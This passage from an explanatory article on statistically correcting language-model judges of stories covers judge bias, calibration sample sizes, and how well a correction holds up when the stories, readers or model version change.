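Lee and colleagues calculated that if half the stories are moving and the two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to beat human judgments alone. On their 2026 conference poster, they examine several judges' error rates on people's choices between chatbot answers, and none of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to help.

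The correction removes the bias. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with the 30% and 10% error rates, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, whatever that share was. Intervals based on the raw share almost never contained it, except when the true share was close to 75%.

With a worse judge, the correction can become useless. If the error rates are 50% and 40%, the correction divides by 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the observed share becomes an error of 20 points. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged whether another model, Gemma 3, had answered biology questions correctly. Mistral's error rates made the divisor only 0.09, and the corrected interval for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

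When the calibration set is a random sample of the collection, the weighted method from *PPI++* is better for yes-or-no judgments too. It gives a poor judge little weight instead of dividing by a number near zero. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons with Claude Opus 4, its intervals were about a third as wide as those from the yes-or-no correction.

Asking the model for a score instead of a yes or no also helps, even if the researcher only wants to know what share of stories moved readers. A 4.9 and a 3.1 may both count as "yes", but the first story is more likely to have moved readers. When Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, corrected scores gave intervals about nine times narrower than corrected yes-or-no judgments did.

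### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the same equation to correct many judges at once. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models. Checking five of those six took about 200 hours.

Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

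A majority vote did not solve the problem, because judges that share a bias outvote the few that flag a mistake. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges marked it invalid worked better. With this rule, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by at most 2.8 percentage points for any of the six models, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

Jain and colleagues' regression did better still. It estimated the valid shares and error rates that best reproduced how often each judge accepted each model's feedback, while keeping them close to the values known from human checks. Its maximum error was 15.8 points with no human-checked sets, and it matched the four-objection rule with one. With five sets, the error on the remaining one fell to 1.2 points, averaged over the six possible choices of left-out set.

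The regression's error of 1.2 points is small partly because the models were similar. Valid feedback made up between 92.8% and 95.4% of the total for five of the six. Predicting each model's share from the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average, roughly twice the regression's error.

Stories would be a harder test than code feedback. If 92.5% of the items in a collection were valid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones would accept 94% of the collection, an error of less than two points. If half of a collection of stories moved readers, a judge with the same rates would call 86% of them moving. The correction would have to remove 36 points of bias, and it would depend heavily on the exact error rates. Readers also often disagree about whether a story is moving, as Jain and colleagues note of subjective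 tasks in general, whereas code feedback has a fairly objective right answer.

### How many stories must readers rate?

The number of stories depends on how precisely the researcher needs to know the bias. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Setting this distance equal to the largest acceptable error and solving for the number of stories gives

> number of stories = (1.96 × standard deviation of the differences / largest acceptable error)²

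In the five-story example, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.47. To estimate the bias to within 0.1 points, readers would have to rate (1.96 × 0.47/0.1)², or about 85 stories. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of stories needed.

| Largest acceptable error in the bias | Stories that readers must rate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 85 |
| 0.05 | 340 |

The standard deviation of the differences is unknown before any ratings are collected, but a pilot of 20 or 30 stories gives a rough estimate. It is wise to plan for a standard deviation somewhat larger than that estimate. Five stories are too few for even a rough estimate. Dividing by four instead of five when calculating their variance, as is usual for a sample, raises the standard deviation to 0.52 and the number of stories needed from 85 to 104.

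Estimating the regression slope precisely takes more stories than estimating the bias. With 85 stories like those in the example, the 95% interval for the slope would extend about 0.23 on either side of 2.25. This uncertainty hardly matters for a story that the model scores near its average of 4. For a story scored one point lower, it could put the corrected score off by 0.23 points, in addition to the error in the bias. Researchers who care most about very weak or very strong stories therefore need a larger calibration set, or one with extra stories from the ends of the model's range. They would have to give those extra stories less weight when estimating an average, because the set would no longer be a simple random sample.

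For a fixed number of ratings, it is better to add stories than to add readers per story. Suppose a researcher can pay for 300 ratings and uses different readers for every story. Ratings of the same story have a variance of 1.2, and the differences between the model's score and the mean human rating would vary across stories with a variance of 0.22 even with very large panels. The variance of the estimated bias is then 0.22 divided by the number of stories, plus 1.2 divided by the total number of ratings. The second term is 0.004 however the researcher divides the ratings among stories.

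| Stories | Readers per story | Standard error of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.079 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.069 |

Unless at least two readers rate some of the stories, though, the researcher cannot tell how much of the error comes from the model and how much from disagreement between readers. Having three readers rate each story makes this possible and raises the standard error by only 0.01.

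## Does a correction still work on other stories, readers and models?

A correction is reliable only when the new stories, readers and model settings resemble those behind the original ratings. In one recent test, a model judge that had agreed fairly well with readers on older stories picked the story by one type of AI writer in 59 of 60 new pairs, while readers were divided. Researchers need fresh human ratings whenever the stories, readers or model settings change, because the model's scores alone can't show whether a correction still holds.

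### A judge chosen on older stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the test. The researchers built their judge from the 97 stories that five students had rated on the Psychological Depth Scale for Harel-Canada and colleagues. In 2024, the best judge of those stories overall was GPT-4o with five personas, whose correlation with the students averaged 0.51. The 2026 team drew the scored examples in their prompt from a fifth of the stories and used the rest to compare several versions of Llama and Qwen models. They kept the best version for each of the scale's five criteria.

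The combined judge's ratings correlated with the students' ratings at 0.646. This figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers measured it on the same stories they used to choose the judge.

The researchers then tested the judge on 60 new pairs of stories, each story 400 to 600 words long. Both stories in a pair had the same premise, such as a dragon that kidnaps a maid by mistake and comes home to find its treasure neatly sorted. A *reasoning model*, which works through a task in text before answering, wrote one story, and a model without this step wrote the other. The judge scored each story separately, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average over the five criteria as its choice. Seven students of English and psychology read the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose one story on each criterion and one overall, with no ties allowed.

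| Pairs | Readers' overall votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |
| All | 55.2% | 59 of 60 |

Comparing 55% with 59 out of 60 exaggerates the disagreement, because the first is a share of votes and the second is a number of pairs. If four of the seven readers had preferred GPT-5 in every pair, it would have received only 57% of the votes, but a judge that always chose GPT-5 would have matched the majority every time. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of error. DeepSeek R1 received 60 of 140 votes, so it can't have won a majority in more than 15 of the 20 pairs, and the judge must have disagreed with the majority in at least four.

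Readers and the judge both favored the reasoning models on emotion provocation. Those models received between 61% and 71% of readers' votes across the three match-ups, and the judge preferred them in 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. Readers and the judge disagreed most on engagement, where the judge preferred the reasoning models in 96% of pairs but readers gave R1 only 39% of the votes.

### Readers who barely agreed

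The seven readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The five students who rated the older stories had an alpha of 0.72.

Much of this drop may come from the task. The older collection ranged from weak AI-written stories to popular human-written ones, and average scores for narrative complexity ran from 2.20 to 3.80. The new stories were much closer in quality, and a reader with no preference still had to pick one. If all seven readers had chosen by coin toss, the majority would still have averaged 4.6 votes, so a majority of four or five in a single pair is weak evidence of a real preference.

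The judge's five versions agreed with each other far more, each preferring the reasoning models in 78% to 96% of comparisons. Three of the five were the same Llama model with different prompts, so their agreement didn't show that they were right.

### Sentence length

The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. Sentence length had a correlation of −0.70 with engagement scores and −0.43 with emotion provocation scores. The researchers suggest that the judge was partly reacting to the reasoning models' style.

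Readers seem to have shared some of this taste, though. The shorter a reasoning model's sentences were compared with its rival's, the more readers preferred its story (correlation −0.59). Sentence length also can't explain the judge's preference for R1, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of about the same length.

The researchers picked one pair as an extreme case. Its premise called for hiding something until the very end. GPT-5's narrator watches someone pack up a childhood home, and the last sentence reveals that the narrator is the house. In GPT-4o's story, a girl struggles to visit her brother's grave on his birthday. Six of the seven readers found GPT-4o's story more emotional, and all seven chose it for empathy. But the judge rated GPT-5's story higher, giving it 5.00 on both criteria and GPT-4o's story 4.70 and 4.90.

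Subtracting a bias or fitting a regression could not have corrected these choices, because neither changes which of two stories scores higher on a criterion. The audit also can't show how large the judge's signed bias was, because the readers gave no scores. All the stories were AI-written, so the judge might do better or worse on human-written ones. The audit used only 20 premises, with one story from each model for each premise, and its readers were seven students from one university. Individual students chose the reasoning model's story in anywhere from 37% to 80% of pairs.

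### AI-written stories among human-written ones

A correction fitted on one collection gives the right average on another only if its remaining errors also average zero there. Landesberg and Narayan point out that this can fail even when the writing prompts stay the same. A different writer produces a different kind of text, and the model's bias may depend on the text.

The authenticity ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected are an example.

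| | Readers' mean | Model's mean | Signed bias | Model's mean minus 1.15 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written stories | 3.27 | 4.42 | +1.15 | 3.27 | 0 |
| AI-written stories | 3.50 | 4.97 | +1.47 | 3.82 | +0.32 |

A correction learned on the human-written stories leaves the model's ratings of the AI-written ones 0.32 points too high. The standard error of the 0.32 figure is about 0.15 if the errors in the four means are independent, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The remaining error also varies by criterion, from +0.55 for novelty to −0.23 for elaboration, where the model's scores were already close to the top of the scale.

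Suppose a magazine fits the authenticity correction when all its submissions are human-written, and later half of them are AI-written. The corrected average will be 0.16 points too high, even though neither the model nor the readers have changed. Separate corrections for human and AI stories would solve this only if the magazine knew which stories were which.

### New authors, genres and tasks

New authors may write less moving stories than the old ones. In the earlier five-story example, the model overrated the two least moving stories by 1.55 points on average, so subtracting the overall bias of 1 would leave a collection of such stories 0.55 points too high. The regression correction would leave it 0.30 points too high. Regression adapts better to a change in quality because it subtracts more from low scores than from high ones, but it still assumes that a given model score corresponds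 to the same average reader rating in both collections.

That assumption can fail when the subject changes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested corrections on tasks that differ much more than two genres of story do, including school mathematics, summaries and computer code. In the main experiment, eight small models estimated the probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on one task, applied it to another, and checked whether the squared error was larger than with no correction.

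| Correction | Made worse when fitted on another task | Made worse when fitted on 16 answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (one adjustable number) | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling (two adjustable numbers) | 34% | 12% |

Sixteen answers from the same task were more useful than 24 from a different one, and the simpler correction was safer in both columns. Reusing a correction from another task was no safer with more accurate models. In tests with four larger models, whose uncorrected estimates were more accurate, Platt scaling from another task made the estimates worse in 55% of cases.

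These tasks had right and wrong answers, and no human readers took part, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a correction would fail when moved from romances to war stories. But the same paper also proves that no method can guarantee a working correction for a new collection from the model's scores alone, and this proof applies to stories too. Suppose a model gives every story in a collection the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the stories moved readers. The scores are identical in both cases, so any method must return the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

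### A new model version or prompt

The correction methods in the previous section assume that the same model, with the same prompt, scored both the calibration stories and the new ones. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and note that researchers usually collect a calibration set once and keep it, because human ratings are expensive. The model is much more likely to change, and Sunkavalli's essay experiment showed that a new version or a reworded prompt can alter how strictly it scores.

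A new model version is the easiest change to correct for. The readers' ratings of the calibration stories are still valid, so a researcher can have the new version score those stories and fit a new correction without collecting more ratings. The exception is a public collection whose ratings may have been in the new model's training data. If the stories or the audience change, the researcher needs new ratings from readers.

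### Which readers set the standard?

Correcting a model to match one group of readers can make it less accurate for another. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* compared three groups of raters on stories of about five sentences, written by 60 people and 60 language models around a few given words. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. The non-experts were 96 people recruited online, with five rating each story. The model raters were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The table shows each group's average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

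| Raters | Human-written stories | AI-written stories | Preference for AI-written stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.19 |
| Models | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 |

On the human-written stories, the models' average was almost the same as the non-experts' and 1.17 points below the experts'. Adding 1.17 points to every score would match the experts' average, but the scores would then be more than a point too high for non-experts. On the AI-written stories, the same correction would raise the models' average to 5.43, which is above the top of the scale and more than three points above the experts' rating.

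Averaging the ratings of experts and non-experts would not solve the problem either. If both groups counted equally, the human-written stories would average 3.02 and the AI-written ones 2.99. A model corrected to match those averages would rate the two kinds of story as almost equally creative, which neither group did.

Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed most from other stories written around the same words, while non-experts and models gave those stories lower ratings. Non-experts and models also favoured stories with a larger number of different words. These preferences were stronger in the models than in the non-experts.

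The groups' averages are not fully comparable because the non-experts rated only 273 of the 431 stories. The experts correctly guessed whether a story was AI-written 94% of the time, so some of their low ratings may reflect a general dislike of AI writing. The ratings also measured creativity rather than emotion, and readers might be less divided about which stories moved them.

Other collections show a similar split between readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, the researchers trained a program to predict, from measurable features of the text, which of two stories that reader would prefer. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. One group, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the other,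 mostly critics and writers, gave more weight to range of themes, rhythm and shifts in sentiment.

Readers' preference for AI-written texts ranged from 58% in a set rated by business students to 2% in a set rated by literary professionals. The difference in readers explains only part of this gap, because the texts also differed. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with synopses by average writers, while the professionals compared AI-written stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*.

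The choice between these standards depends on what the scores are for, so it can't be settled by statistics alone. A magazine that wants to know how strongly its stories will move subscribers should recruit subscribers as raters. A literary prize could reasonably use its jury. If the audience contains groups that disagree, fitting a separate correction for each group and reporting each result is better than correcting the model to an overall average that may not describe any of them.

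### A routine for re-checking

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* recommends checking a judge against people on the kind of text it will actually score. Landesberg and Narayan do this by collecting a small set of trusted ratings for each new system, period or group of users, and testing whether the corrected scores are right on average. Researchers keep the correction if it passes, and otherwise fit a new one or stop making claims about the level of the scores. In their experiment, a correction fitted on one chatbot's answers passed for three other systems but failed for a fourth that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, because the corrected scores were too high.

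For stories, the routine could look like this:

1. Record the exact model version, prompt, scale and number of runs, and keep them fixed. If any of them changes, have the model score the calibration stories again and refit the correction.
2. Draw a random sample from each new collection, without looking at the model's scores, and have readers from the intended audience rate it.
3. Subtract the readers' mean from the corrected score for each story. Calculate the average error with its confidence interval, both overall and for each subgroup that matters, such as genre or AI-written and human-written stories.
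4. Do the same for stories with low, middling and high corrected scores.
5. Keep, refit or abandon the correction according to limits set before seeing the results.

The subgroups matter because the overall error can be small even when the error in one subgroup is large. In the magazine example, the overall error of 0.16 points would be within a limit of 0.25, but the error of 0.32 on AI-written stories would not. Step 4 catches a different problem. Suppose half the stories have a corrected score of 2 and half have a 4, but readers give the first half a 4 and the second half a 2. The average error is zero, although every score is wrong by two points.

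For step 5, researchers can use the equivalence test described earlier, with a limit of 0.25 points. They keep the correction if it passes, refit it if the whole confidence interval lies outside the limits, and collect more ratings otherwise. If the errors for individual stories have a standard deviation of 0.5, a correction with an average error of zero has a 90% chance of passing with about 45 stories. Each subgroup needs about that many. The calculation assumes that no two stories share readers.

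A researcher who can collect only 15 or 20 new ratings is better off using them to refit the correction than to test whether the old one has failed. Afrin and Shihab developed a test that almost never rejects a good correction, but in simulations it detected only 13% of the bad ones, even with 1,024 rated answers from the new task. With only 15 or 20 ratings, the researcher should re-estimate the bias and keep the old slope.

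Sometimes the problem is the model rather than the correction. A simple test is to compare the refitted scores with a baseline that gives every story the readers' overall average. If the refitted scores don't have a smaller squared error than the baseline on stories left out of the fitting, the model isn't helping to tell moving stories from unmoving ones, and an editor should stop using it to choose between stories.
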